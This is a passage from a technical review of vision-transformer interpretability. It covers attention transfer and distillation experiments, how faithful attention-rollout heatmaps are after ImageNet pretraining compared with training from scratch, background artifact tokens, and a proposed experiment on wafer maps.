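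The comparison includes only one training run per model, so a slight difference could be chance. Repeating the measurement on one trained model changed its score very little (a standard deviation of 0.004), but that doesn't cover variation between training runs. Position-SHAP measures reliance on position embeddings, not attention itself. The embeddings influence attention through the queries and keys, but they also affect the value vectors and everything after them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning can readjust a pretrained model's reliance on position embeddings than that its attention in particular survives.

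### Attention copy and attention distillation

Fine-tuning transfers all the pretrained weights, so it can't show what the attention alone contributes. Li and colleagues isolated that contribution by transferring only the attention from a pretrained network (the "teacher") to a new one (the "student").

In attention copy, every image passes through both the teacher and the student. The teacher's weights stay frozen, and its attention matrices replace the student's in every layer and head. The student starts from random weights and learns everything else from the labels: the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the classification head. Because the student still needs the teacher after training, the method is more an experimental tool than a practical one.

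In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention, and an extra loss penalises it for departing from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\mathcal H\!\left(A^{\text{teacher}}_{\ell,h},\,A^{\text{student}}_{\ell,h}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the cross-entropy of the student's attention weights with the teacher's as the target, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers the heads of the chosen layers, by default the first 18 of 24. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

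The main experiment used the MAE network as the teacher and ImageNet classification as the task.

| Training | What comes from the teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Nothing | 83.0% |
| Attention copy | Pretrained attention | 85.1% |
| Attention copy from the fine-tuned network | Attention adapted to the task | 85.6% |
| Attention distillation | A target for attention during training | 85.7% |
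| Fine-tuning | All pretrained weights | 85.7% |

Attention copy recovered 78% of the improvement that fine-tuning brings, and distillation recovered all of it. The teacher had learned only to fill in missing patches, without labels. Copying the attention of an untrained network gave 72.7% accuracy, far below training from scratch, so the benefit comes from what the teacher learned.

Adapting attention to the task accounts for 0.5 of the 2.7 points, as the third row shows. Li and colleagues conclude that adaptation is helpful but not crucial. Copying only the queries also gave 85.6%, perhaps because the student could then learn its own keys and adjust where it attends. That student's attention did not closely resemble the pretrained or the fine-tuned network's, and it was less similar to them than the attention of a less accurate student that copied only the keys. High similarity to the fine-tuned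 network's attention is therefore not a reliable sign that attention suits the task.

The last layers are the most likely to need adapting. In a separate test of distillation, accuracy was 85.3% with 18 layers, 85.5% with 21 and 85.1% with all 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher's last layers suit reconstruction better than classification. When they left layer 24 free to learn its own attention, its attention in example images looked like that of a network trained from scratch. But when they copied attention into only some of the layers, the later layers helped more than the early ones. So the later layers' attention contains much of what is useful in pretraining, though the last few layers may fit the new task poorly.

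### What the averages lose

Li and colleagues also averaged the teacher's attention in various ways before copying it. All four averages gave lower accuracy than training from scratch (83.0%):

| Averaged over | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% |
| Layers | 82.7% |
| Heads | 82.2% |
| Query tokens | 79.9% |
| Images | 79.7% |

The poor result from averaging attention over images confirms that useful attention varies from one image to the next. A comparison of average maps, like the one on EEG, would miss that variation. The result from averaging over heads matters for heatmaps because final-layer attention and rollout both average the heads. The pattern that helped the student was spread over separate heads, and their average did not keep enough of it. Li and colleagues point out that better training settings might raise these numbers, but the gap to 85.1% is large.

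### Attention from one dataset, task from another

The main experiment used the same images for pretraining and for the task. This makes it a best case, and a poor model for a network pretrained on ImageNet and then used on photographs of machine parts. Li and colleagues also transferred attention from ImageNet to iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals sorted by species.

| Dataset | From scratch | Attention copy | Attention distillation | Fine-tuning | Share of the improvement that copying recovers |
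|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 78% |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% | 74% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 79.9% | 48% |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 66% |

They count this as a limitation, since both methods now fall several points short of fine-tuning. They suspect that the frozen teacher's attention doesn't suit the new images. The loss is moderate as a share of the possible improvement, though, and on the 2017 dataset copying recovered almost as large a share as it did on ImageNet. Attention from ImageNet still added 7 to 19 points on these datasets. Species photographs are much closer to ImageNet than product photographs are, so the benefit for inspection could be smaller.

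### When transferred attention does harm

In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of pretrained transformers. They trained each student for 20 epochs on ImageNet with three random seeds, and compared it with a student of the same size trained from scratch for just as long.

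Transferring attention from seven families improved the student's performance: DeiT, DINO, MoCov3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM. Transferring it from the other four made the student perform worse than it did with no transfer: DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers (extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch), CLIP and BEiTv2. The largest gain was 13.9 points and the largest loss was 5.1.

The largest gain came from DeiT-Tiny, which Jia and colleagues fine-tuned on product photographs. DeiT had learned ImageNet's labels during pretraining, so its attention already suited the task in this test. But attention from DeiT-Small, the next size up, also helped on iNaturalist, where distillation raised accuracy by 15 to 18 points. These results don't suggest that DeiT attention is badly suited to new tasks.

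The gains look much larger than in the 2024 experiment partly because the training was short. After 20 epochs, a small student without transfer had reached only 63.1%, so a good part of the benefit may be faster learning. Qin and colleagues extended the training to 100 epochs for two helpful and two harmful families, and the division between them persisted.

The term "attention copy" also has different meanings in the two papers. Qin and colleagues describe copying and freezing the attention layers' weights, so that the student computes attention from its own tokens. Elsewhere they write that the copied maps equal the teacher's by construction, which would be true only if the student received the teacher's maps directly. The distillation results avoid this ambiguity and divide the families in the same way.

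Qin and colleagues trace the failures to differences in architecture. DINOv2 and BEiTv2 use LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each attention and feed-forward part by learned factors. CLIP has an extra normalisation before its first layer. BEiTv2 also adds a learned term to the attention scores that depends on the distance between patches. The standard student has none of these. When they added the missing components to the student, with random starting values, all four failures became gains. For BEiTv2, attention copy went from 4.5 points below the baseline to 17.9 above it. Adding only LayerScale or only the distance term was not enough.

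Students that had the components but did not receive the teacher's attention were 2.3 to 3.0 points less accurate than standard students. The improvement must therefore come from how the components work together with that attention.

Under distillation, the standard student matched DINOv2's attention almost perfectly in the first nine layers but diverged sharply in the last three, in both the class token's row and the patches' rows. Even with those three layers left free, the student scored 3.2 points below the baseline, so matching the teacher's attention in the first nine layers did not help without the right architecture. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this problem because the network keeps its own architecture.

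One of their control experiments suggests that attention may not be the most valuable part of a pretrained network. They gave a small transformer either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights of a pretrained DeiT, then trained the whole network. Accuracy was 66.0% with neither, 71.7% with the attention weights and 77.7% with the feed-forward weights, which rollout leaves out.

### Useful attention and good localisation

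Qin and colleagues tested whether attention that outlines objects well also transfers well. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew boxes around the bright regions of each teacher's final-layer attention map at many brightness thresholds and measured how often a box matched the one a person had drawn.

| Teacher | Localisation score | Effect of transfer to a standard student |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-Base | 79.9% | Gain |
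| DINOv2-Base | 69.8% | Loss |
| CLIP-Base | 68.9% | Loss |
| DeiT-Base | 51.6% | Gain |

DeiT had the worst attention maps of the four, but its attention still helped. Correcting the student's architecture improved accuracy with both DINOv2 and BEiTv2 as teachers, but the maps' localisation rose from 76.1% to 83.7% with DINOv2 and fell from 68.2% to 51.6% with BEiTv2. How well attention outlines an object is evidently separate from how useful it is to a classifier. The transfer experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether attention ranks patches by their effect on the decision, which is a third property.

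### Routing information and ranking patches

Attention copy gives a strong reason not to assume that useful attention is also faithful. A student that copies the MAE teacher's attention reaches 85.1% accuracy, but its attention map for any photograph was fixed before its training on labels began. Two students that copied the same teacher for different tasks would have identical maps, like the scratch and stain detectors on their shared backbone.

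In the transfer experiments, the features of attention-transfer students were no more similar to the fine-tuned network's than those of a network trained from scratch were. The distilled student and the fine-tuned network both reached 85.7% accuracy. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 86.3%, so they must have made different mistakes. The two networks therefore had different decision boundaries, even though their attention was similar in most layers.

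To classify well, a network needs the evidence to reach the class token, but the evidence does not need the largest attention weight. Suppose a classifier is fine-tuned to detect scratches on metal parts, and its inherited attention favours the edge of a part over the patch with the scratch. Fine-tuning can leave those weights unchanged and change the value vectors until the scratch affects the margin more than the edge does. The classifier then works, but its attention map still ranks the edge above the scratch.

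Training does not necessarily correct this. Let $s_j$ be the score of patch $j$ before the softmax, $a_j$ its attention weight, $v_j$ its value vector, $o$ the head's output and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s_j}=a_j\; g\cdot(v_j-o).$$

Once the network classifies the training images confidently, $g$ is close to zero and attention stops changing, whether or not it ranks the patches correctly. Because of the factor $a_j$, fine-tuning also does little to increase attention to a patch that had almost none after pretraining. A network trained from random weights avoids this problem because it starts with about the same attention on every patch. Pretraining could plausibly leave attention partially aligned in this way, but the size of the effect is unknown.

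The same reasoning doesn't show that from-scratch attention is more faithful. In one example from Li and colleagues, pretrained attention separated the object from the branch and background around it, while from-scratch attention fell more on those surroundings. They think the from-scratch network used the background as evidence. If so, its map could still be the faithful one, even though it looks worse and comes from a less accurate classifier.

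The product-defect scores are weak evidence against leftover ImageNet attention being the main problem. Fine-tuning usually changes late layers most, so if leftover attention were the main problem, final-layer attention should have done comparatively well. Instead, it had a worse deletion score than rollout, which includes the early layers that probably changed least. The evidence is weak because final-layer attention also did worse than rollout on the wafer maps, where the network was trained from scratch.

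A more direct test would compute rollout maps for the same photograph from the fine-tuned classifier and the original ImageNet network, then score both against the fine-tuned classifier. If the original network's map ranks the patches equally well, fine-tuning has done nothing to align attention with the decision. A clearly better map from the fine-tuned classifier would mean that attention has adapted and that its remaining errors need not come from pretraining.

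## How faithfulness varies with the kind of pretraining

Several groups have compared the heatmaps of transformers that had different pretraining but the same final task. Only some measured faithfulness, and most did not include a network trained from scratch. Their results still bear on two parts of the partial-alignment claim: whether rollout generally does badly on ImageNet-pretrained networks, and whether supervised pretraining, which DeiT-Tiny had, is worse for attention than other kinds.

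### Labels or captions before the final task

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, started from a ViT-B/16 (the Base size, with 16-pixel patches) pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it in two stages on CUB-200, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In the first stage, one copy of the network learned to classify the species, and another learned to caption the photographs by feeding its output to the language model GPT-2, which stayed mostly frozen. The captions describe each bird's appearance without naming the species or mentioning the background. In the second stage, they added a classification head to both copies and gave them the same five epochs of fine-tuning on species labels.

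Kibria and Lafond then removed patches in order of rollout score, filled the gaps with the median colour of the training images, and tracked the probability of the correct species. Removing the most salient patches first gives a deletion score, and removing the least salient first gives the equivalent of an insertion score. They repeated the experiment on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which has 7,349 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, and on the birds with a larger model, ViT-L/16. The last column of the table is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

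| Test | First stage | Accuracy | Most salient first (lower is better) | Least salient first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ViT-B/16 | Labels | 85.7% | 0.120 | 0.782 | 0.662 |
| | Captions | 84.7% | 0.090 | 0.714 | 0.624 |
| Pets, ViT-B/16 | Labels | 93.8% | 0.325 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| | Captions | 92.4% | 0.279 | 0.772 | 0.494 |
| Birds, ViT-L/16 | Labels | 87.1% | 0.181 | 0.751 | 0.570 |
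| | Captions | 84.5% | 0.157 | 0.698 | 0.542 |

Kibria and Lafond conclude that captioning made the networks depend more on the patches that rollout ranks highest, while training on labels made them slightly more robust to losing the lowest-ranked ones. But the captioned networks may have been more sensitive to losing any patches, since both of their scores are lower in every test. Taking the difference between the scores removes much of this effect, and the difference favours labels on the birds and captions on the pets. So the experiments don't show a consistent effect of captioning on faithfulness.

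The two copies also differ in how long they trained on labels. On the birds, the first copy trained on species labels for ten epochs in total and the second for five, which could easily make the second less confident. Kibria and Lafond divide their plotted curves by the probability for the intact photograph, which partly corrects for this. If they don't divide the scores in their tables the same way, a less confident network would score lower in both columns.

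The reported p-values are extremely small, but they come from 8,646 pairs of scores that include every test photograph three times, once per training run. They show a real difference between these trained networks, but they don't establish one between the recipes in general, because each recipe had only three runs.

Captioning did improve localisation. The share of rollout's total weight that fell on the background dropped from 61% to 56% on the birds. On the pets it dropped from 42% to 38%, even though the pet captions, which another model generated, describe the surroundings as well as the animal. The bird network trained only on labels put most of its rollout weight on the background and still had a deletion score of 0.120. This is possible because deletion depends only on the order of the patches, and many low-weight patches on the background can add up to more than a few high-weight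 patches on the bird.

A gradient-weighted rollout did worse than plain rollout on the birds with ViT-B/16 (a deletion score of 0.176 after training on labels) but better with ViT-L/16 (0.143). It gives each head one weight, the mean of its gradient, so it cannot change how patches rank within a head. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, another method that weighted whole heads did about as well as plain rollout.

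### What the bird and pet scores imply about ImageNet

These results suggest that ImageNet pretraining does not generally harm rollout. Every network in the table started from ImageNet weights, and rollout separated important patches from unimportant ones in all of them. The smallest difference in the table is 0.473, whereas a random ranking would average zero. Jia and colleagues measured a difference of 0.468 for a wafer transformer trained from scratch and 0.085 for a pretrained DeiT-Tiny on product photographs.

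Those numbers can't be used to rank the networks, because the average deletion curve must end near 0.005 with 200 about equally common species but can stay near 1 for defective parts. In *What Helps---and What Hurts*, rollout's deletion score was 0.205 on ImageNet but 0.714 on two-class images from VOC and 0.705 on two-class images from COCO, another set of everyday photographs. DeiT-Tiny's score of 0.770 on the product photographs looks less unusual beside the two-class scores.

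Birds and pets are also easy cases for inherited attention. ImageNet contains several bird categories, as Kibria and Lafond point out, and many dog breeds, so a pretrained network's attention already suits these animals. Scratches on metal nuts are much further from anything in ImageNet. Pretraining could therefore leave attention well aligned for tasks like classifying birds and pets but poorly aligned for tasks involving scratches.

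Kibria and Lafond did not score a random ranking. The differences are large enough that rollout clearly beat chance, but a random ranking would still help compare the two copies. Suppose it scored 0.45 on the network trained on labels and 0.40 on the captioned one. Rollout would then improve on chance by 0.33 and 0.31 respectively, and the captioned network's lead on deletion would disappear. The paper also did not score a fixed map that is bright in the middle, so some of rollout's success could come from birds tending to appear there.

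The experiment also has no network trained from scratch. Kibria and Lafond explain that such training gave much lower accuracy and did not converge reliably, so they started every network from the ImageNet weights. They therefore measured the effect of an extra training stage after ImageNet, not the effect of ImageNet itself. The attention of a network trained from scratch could have scored above or below 0.662 at ranking the patches, and all the scores in the table are consistent with pretraining making the ranking moderately worse.

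### Four pretrained transformers on medical images

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, fine-tuned four public models on two tasks, sorting 17,092 microscope images of blood cells into eight types and classifying 780 breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. ViT, DeiT and Swin had supervised pretraining. The fourth model, DINO, learns without labels by training a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself on different views of the same image.

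Deletion and insertion tests measured the faithfulness of Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted rollout on 520 blood-cell images and 117 ultrasound images.

| Task | Network | Accuracy | Grad-CAM, deletion | Grad-CAM, insertion | Gradient rollout, deletion | Gradient rollout, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | ViT | 98.7% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| | DeiT | 98.1% | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
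| | DINO | 97.0% | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| | Swin | 98.6% | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound | ViT | 87.2% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | DeiT | 79.5% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| | DINO | 80.8% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| | Swin | 89.7% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Barekatain and Glocker conclude that DINO with Grad-CAM gives the most faithful maps, and it does have the best result on all four of those scores. They also write that Grad-CAM consistently outperforms gradient rollout across architectures, but in their own results Grad-CAM has the worse deletion score on both tasks for ViT and Swin, and the worse insertion score on blood cells for Swin.

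DINO's advantage mostly disappears in the attention-based maps. On ultrasound, the three plain transformers have gradient-rollout scores within 0.03 of one another. On blood cells, DINO has the best deletion score, but its insertion score is no better than DeiT's. Self-supervised pretraining may therefore have improved the features and gradients that Grad-CAM uses without improving attention much.

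Even the Grad-CAM result is not clearly due to pretraining. The supervised ViT was Base size, the DINO network Small, and the DeiT Tiny, so model size changed whenever pretraining did. A fair test would use one architecture for all the training methods. Barekatain and Glocker also report only one fine-tuned network per model and no random ranking, and they don't explain how they adapted rollout to Swin, which has no class token.

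### Where attention points, with and without pretraining

In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) trained a single architecture, ViT-B/16, on four medical tasks, starting from random weights, supervised ImageNet weights, or self-supervised ImageNet weights from either DINO or masked autoencoding (MAE). For each task, medical experts drew a box around the diseased region in 50 images. The table gives the share of images in which the brightest point of the final-layer attention map fell inside the box.

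| Task | From scratch | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the colon | 96% | 36% | 68% | 96% |
| Breast tumours in MRI | 18% | 30% | 52% | 36% |
| Inflammation of the oesophagus | 98% | 88% | 96% | 82% |
| Abnormalities in bone X-rays | 40% | 94% | 90% | 76% |

This measures localisation, not faithfulness. Neither training from scratch nor supervised pretraining has a general advantage. From-scratch attention hit the polyps far more often than supervised attention did and the bone abnormalities far less often, and the two averages over the four tasks are almost equal (63% and 62%). DINO averages 77% and MAE 73%, but neither is best on every task.

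Chung and colleagues also drew the tightest box around the brightest 5% of each map and measured its overlap with the experts' box, which changes some of these results. On the polyps, from-scratch and supervised attention scored nearly the same (0.45 and 0.42), despite the gap of 60 percentage points in the table. On the oesophagus, where the experts' boxes were often large and therefore easy to hit, from-scratch attention had the most hits but the lowest overlap.

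The networks trained from scratch were also less accurate than the pretrained ones, by about 4 points on polyps and 16 points on the oesophagus. One network's attention hit the diseased region 98% of the time, but the network was only 69% accurate on two equally common classes, so localisation can't be used to measure alignment with the decision.

For the network trained from scratch, the class-specific method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines attention with relevance scores and gradients, hit the polyp in 54% of images, compared with 96% for plain attention. Chung and colleagues treat more hits as better, but the class-specific map could be more faithful if the network relied partly on something other than the polyp.

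Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, which used the same polyp images and the same four kinds of starting weights. For each image that shows a polyp, they tried dropping every patch token in turn, permanently removed the one that lowered the network's confidence most, and repeated this until the prediction changed to "no polyp". Like attention masking, this method avoids artificial pixels, and it stops at the decision boundary.

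The from-scratch and MAE networks needed more removals than the supervised and DINO networks, and their single most important tokens mattered less. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the first two rely on evidence spread over a larger area. They once write the opposite, that the supervised and DINO networks rely on more tokens, but this conflicts with the rest of their discussion. The number of removals also depends on how far each image starts from the boundary, so a network with larger margins would need more removals even if it used the same evidence.

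Kang and colleagues found that in some images the tokens that mattered to the classifier were medically irrelevant, particularly for the MAE and from-scratch networks. In the study by Chung and colleagues, networks trained in these two ways had the attention that hit the polyps most often. A classifier may therefore attend to the disease while also using medically irrelevant parts of the image. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies trained separate networks and Kang and colleagues did not score attention maps. Scoring attention against the order in which their method removes tokens would test alignment directly.

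Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, also found no consistent pattern using other heatmaps. They tested 11 networks on two sets of chest X-rays and the pet photographs. Pretraining usually raised accuracy but did not consistently improve localisation. All seven networks they trained from scratch were convolutional, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of pretraining on a transformer.

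### How the pretraining objective shapes attention

Attention probably depends on the pretraining objective. Supervised training rewards a network only for encoding the right class in the class token, regardless of how the information gets there. Predicting missing patches requires information about every part of the image. Contrastive methods and DINO train a network to recognise an image from different crops, which favours whatever the crops have in common, often the main object.

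*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six versions of ViT-B/16, two for each kind of training. For each head in each layer, the researchers averaged the class token's attention over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. With DINO and MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, the averaged maps from later layers showed blobs in the centre of the image. Walmer and colleagues attribute these to heads that follow the main object, which photographers usually centre. The maps were more varied with MAE and BEiT, which reconstruct missing parts of images.

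In the supervised network and in CLIP, which learns from image captions, attention instead settled into a few scattered bright points from the middle layers on. These points recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent relation to the scene. The features kept improving in those layers, so this was not a sign of failed training. Walmer and colleagues suggest that scene analysis was complete by the later layers, which were computing the final answer.

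In all six networks, the overlap between attention and the objects' outlines stopped improving between layers 3 and 6, and in the supervised network and CLIP it then dropped sharply. Final-layer attention in a supervised network is therefore a poor guide to where the object is, while rollout also includes the earlier layers, where attention matched the object better. This may partly explain rollout's lead over final-layer attention on DeiT-Tiny, although the wafer transformer trained from scratch showed a similar lead.

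In newer models, the quality of attention maps depends less closely on the pretraining objective. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, averaged the last-layer attention of four public models over ImageNet's validation images. They found isolated bright patches, known as artifacts, in the supervised DeiT III, in CLIP and in the self-supervised DINOv2. A version of DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers had much cleaner maps.

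Nozawa and colleagues then trained networks with two additional losses that push different heads to represent different regions. The average attention map's overlap with the object rose from 63.7% to 67.3%, but classification became slightly worse. Attention that outlined objects better also did not improve classification in the attention-transfer experiments.

### Background patches that attract attention

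Attention to the bright patches is useful to the network but misleading to someone reading the attention map. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these patches to a small number of patch tokens with unusually long vectors. The tokens appear where a patch resembles its neighbours, such as on a plain wall or in the sky, and contain little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. The paper concluded that the network reuses redundant patches to store this information. Registers give the network somewhere else to store it.

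In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models. They trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet classes from a single token.

| Model | Class token | Ordinary patch token | Token with a long vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DeiT III, medium | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
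| OpenCLIP, base | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DINOv2, small | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |

In DeiT III, one of these tokens identifies the class almost as well as the class token does, so attention to it can matter a great deal even if the patch's pixels don't. Removing such a patch wastes a step of the deletion test, and the network may use another plain patch for storage instead.

Darcet and colleagues found tokens with long vectors mainly in large models. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in smaller models, including the small DeiT III, though not in DINO or the base-sized DINOv2. They also found that a bright patch in an attention map doesn't always have a long vector. In the large DINOv2, one patch dominated the attention map but had a vector of ordinary length, so checking vector lengths alone would miss it.

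*Attention Sink in Transformers* describes another role for such patches. According to this 2026 survey, they tend to lie in the background near the image borders, and their activations change so little between images that they work like a constant bias. Suppose attention to one of them adds the same vector $u$ to the class token for every image. Ignoring later layers, the margin between classes $c$ and $k$ then changes by

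$$(w_c-w_k)\cdot u,$$

which is the same for every photograph, just like the constant $b_c-b_k$ in the head. The patch would have a large attention weight and no connection to the evidence in the image. This doesn't fit the tokens in the table, whose content clearly varies with the class, so the two accounts may describe different tokens or different models.

Gradients can filter out some of these patches. *DEX-AR* (2026) compares raw attention with gradient-based heatmaps in models that generate text about images. Bright background tokens had almost no gradient for the predicted word, so they did not appear in the gradient-based maps. The comparison covers only a few example images. A token that stores a summary of the whole image could also still have a large gradient.

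A related bias appears even when the task does not change. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how similar each patch token is to the class token in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels. The most similar patches were mostly background. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy and in one case raised it by 1.2 points. Masking the least similar patches first reduced accuracy sharply.

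A heatmap of this similarity would therefore get a very poor deletion score. Shi and colleagues describe the class token as attending to the background, but they measured feature similarity, which can be high even when attention weights are low, so their result doesn't show that rollout has the same fault.

The most similar patch fell on the object in about 42% of photographs early in training and 44% at the end, so the bias toward the background was there almost from the start. Adding registers did not help (41.5%, compared with 42.7% without them). Shi and colleagues attribute the bias to labels that describe the whole image and to attention that can reach every patch. If they are right, avoiding ImageNet pretraining would not avoid the problem, because both conditions also hold for a transformer trained from scratch on wafer maps or product photographs.

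### Whether fine-tuning removes the background tokens

The supervised network that Walmer and colleagues studied had already been fine-tuned once, from full ImageNet to the 1,000-class subset, and its scattered bright points were still there. This is weak evidence about inspection tasks, because the images and objective hardly changed between the two stages. The points could also have formed again during fine-tuning.

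Several groups have developed procedures to remove artifacts from pretrained models. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, traced the artifacts in DINOv2 to a dominant direction in the network's weights and repaired them by fine-tuning on a small dataset with a penalty designed for the purpose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, added registers to existing models and trained a small part of the weights to match cleaned-up features from the original. These repairs show that the artifacts depend on weights that fine-tuning can change. Ordinary fine-tuning may not have the same effect, because both repairs used a training target that rewarded cleaner features.

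A classification loss does not directly reward a model for getting rid of its background tokens, and the indirect benefit seems small. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the DINOv2 models with registers were only 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than those without. A fine-tuned classifier can probably keep these tokens without losing much accuracy, although full fine-tuning on very different images might still disrupt them.

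*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the long vectors and edits their activations to mimic registers, without retraining. Scoring a fine-tuned classifier's rollout maps before and after this edit would show how much the background tokens harm faithfulness. The edit must leave the predictions nearly unchanged, or the two sets of maps would explain different decisions.

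DeiT-Tiny's rollout maps had the highest overlap with the marked product defects, which would be unexpected if background tokens had dominated the maps. This is a small reason to doubt that those tokens were the main problem. But the overlap measure may have counted half of each photograph as highlighted, so it could have missed a few bright background patches. The deletion test would remove those patches first, which is when they would hurt the score the most.

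## How to compare pretrained and from-scratch training fairly

Testing whether ImageNet pretraining leaves attention less aligned with the decision requires networks that differ only in their initial weights, and an alignment score that is comparable across them. A few published studies come close, but none appears to have scored the attention maps of a pretrained and a from-scratch transformer this way on the same data.

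### The closest existing comparisons

*A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) measured faithfulness, but on a convolutional network. Llorente and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. Their heatmaps rank pixels by the gradient of the class score. They removed the highest-ranked pixels first, tracked the share of test images that kept their original predicted class, and computed the area under that curve. A lower area means more faithful heatmaps.

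| Fill | Gradients used | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | All, ignoring the sign | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Black | Positive | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Black | Where the predicted class has the highest of any class | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| White | All, ignoring the sign | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| White | Negative | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| White | Where the predicted class has the lowest of any class | 0.16 | 0.23 |

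The from-scratch network has the better score in every row, which fits the claim about inherited attention. But the pretrained network was much more accurate (97% against 84%), and a more confident network tends to keep its prediction longer whichever pixels are removed. Llorente and colleagues give no score for a random ranking. If a random ranking had scored 0.30 on the from-scratch network and 0.45 on the pretrained one, the positive-gradient map would have improved on chance by 0.16 and 0.24 respectively, and the pretrained network would have had the better result.

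Cedro and Chlebus compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet. They trained three networks per recipe, but they measured localisation. They used three datasets, five kinds of heatmap and two measures, which gave 30 comparisons. Pretraining was significantly better in 8, training from scratch was equal or better in 4, and 18 showed no significant difference.

They also tested domain-specific pretraining, using a DenseNet-121 pretrained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It failed to converge on two of the datasets. On the third, X-rays showing air around the lung, it separated the classes as well as the from-scratch version (both had an AUC of 0.86). All four significant differences favoured training from scratch, but the effects were tiny. With the plain gradient map, 3.3% of the top-ranked pixels fell inside the marked region for the from-scratch network and 1.4% for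 the pretrained one, which is about the average for a random ranking.

Chung and colleagues have the closest design for transformers, but they too measured localisation, and their from-scratch networks were less accurate. The accuracy gap between from-scratch and supervised networks was smallest for polyps and breast tumours. From-scratch attention hit the marked region more often than supervised attention on the polyps, but less often on the tumours.

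*Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise* (2024) shows rollout maps from a small transformer trained on partly wrong labels, with and without self-supervised pretraining. The maps without pretraining look noisier and more spread out. Nobody scored them, and their appearance is a poor guide to how they would score, since the scattered maps of "Donut" wafers had an excellent deletion score.

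### One dataset, one architecture, four starting points

The wafer maps are a good place to start because they have nine classes and a from-scratch transformer reaches 80% balanced accuracy on them. An existing ImageNet network needs little adaptation to these small single-channel images. A researcher can enlarge each map from 64 to 256 pixels without smoothing and repeat its channel three times. Each of DeiT-Tiny's 16-pixel patches then covers a 4 by 4 block of the original map, as in the audit, and the network has the same 256 patches, 12 layers and 3 heads as the audit's transformer. Every version of the network should use these enlarged maps.

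| Version | Starting weights | What the wafer labels train |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Random | Everything |
| Fine-tuned | ImageNet | Everything |
| Frozen | ImageNet | Only the classification head |
| Target-pretrained | Random, then self-supervised training on the wafer images alone | Everything |

The difference between the fine-tuned and from-scratch versions is the total effect of ImageNet pretraining on this task.

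The frozen version shows how well ImageNet attention scores without adaptation, since the wafer labels cannot change its maps. It also makes different decisions from the fine-tuned version, so a difference between their scores could come from the classifier or the attention map. To isolate the map's effect, the researcher should also score the frozen network's attention on the fine-tuned classifier.

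The target-pretrained version has an extra training stage but was never trained on ImageNet. If its attention is also less aligned than the from-scratch network's, the likely cause is that attention was mostly fixed before the network learned the task, rather than anything specific to ImageNet. Comparing the target-pretrained version with the fine-tuned one is less informative, because ImageNet has far more images than the target dataset and DeiT also learned from labels. A fifth version with self-supervised ImageNet weights would remove the difference in labels.

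*Pretrained ViTs Yield Versatile Representations For Medical Images* (2023) reports its best accuracy, by a small margin, with self-supervised training on images from the task's own domain. To isolate the effect of ImageNet pretraining, the self-supervised stage has to start from random weights rather than ImageNet weights.

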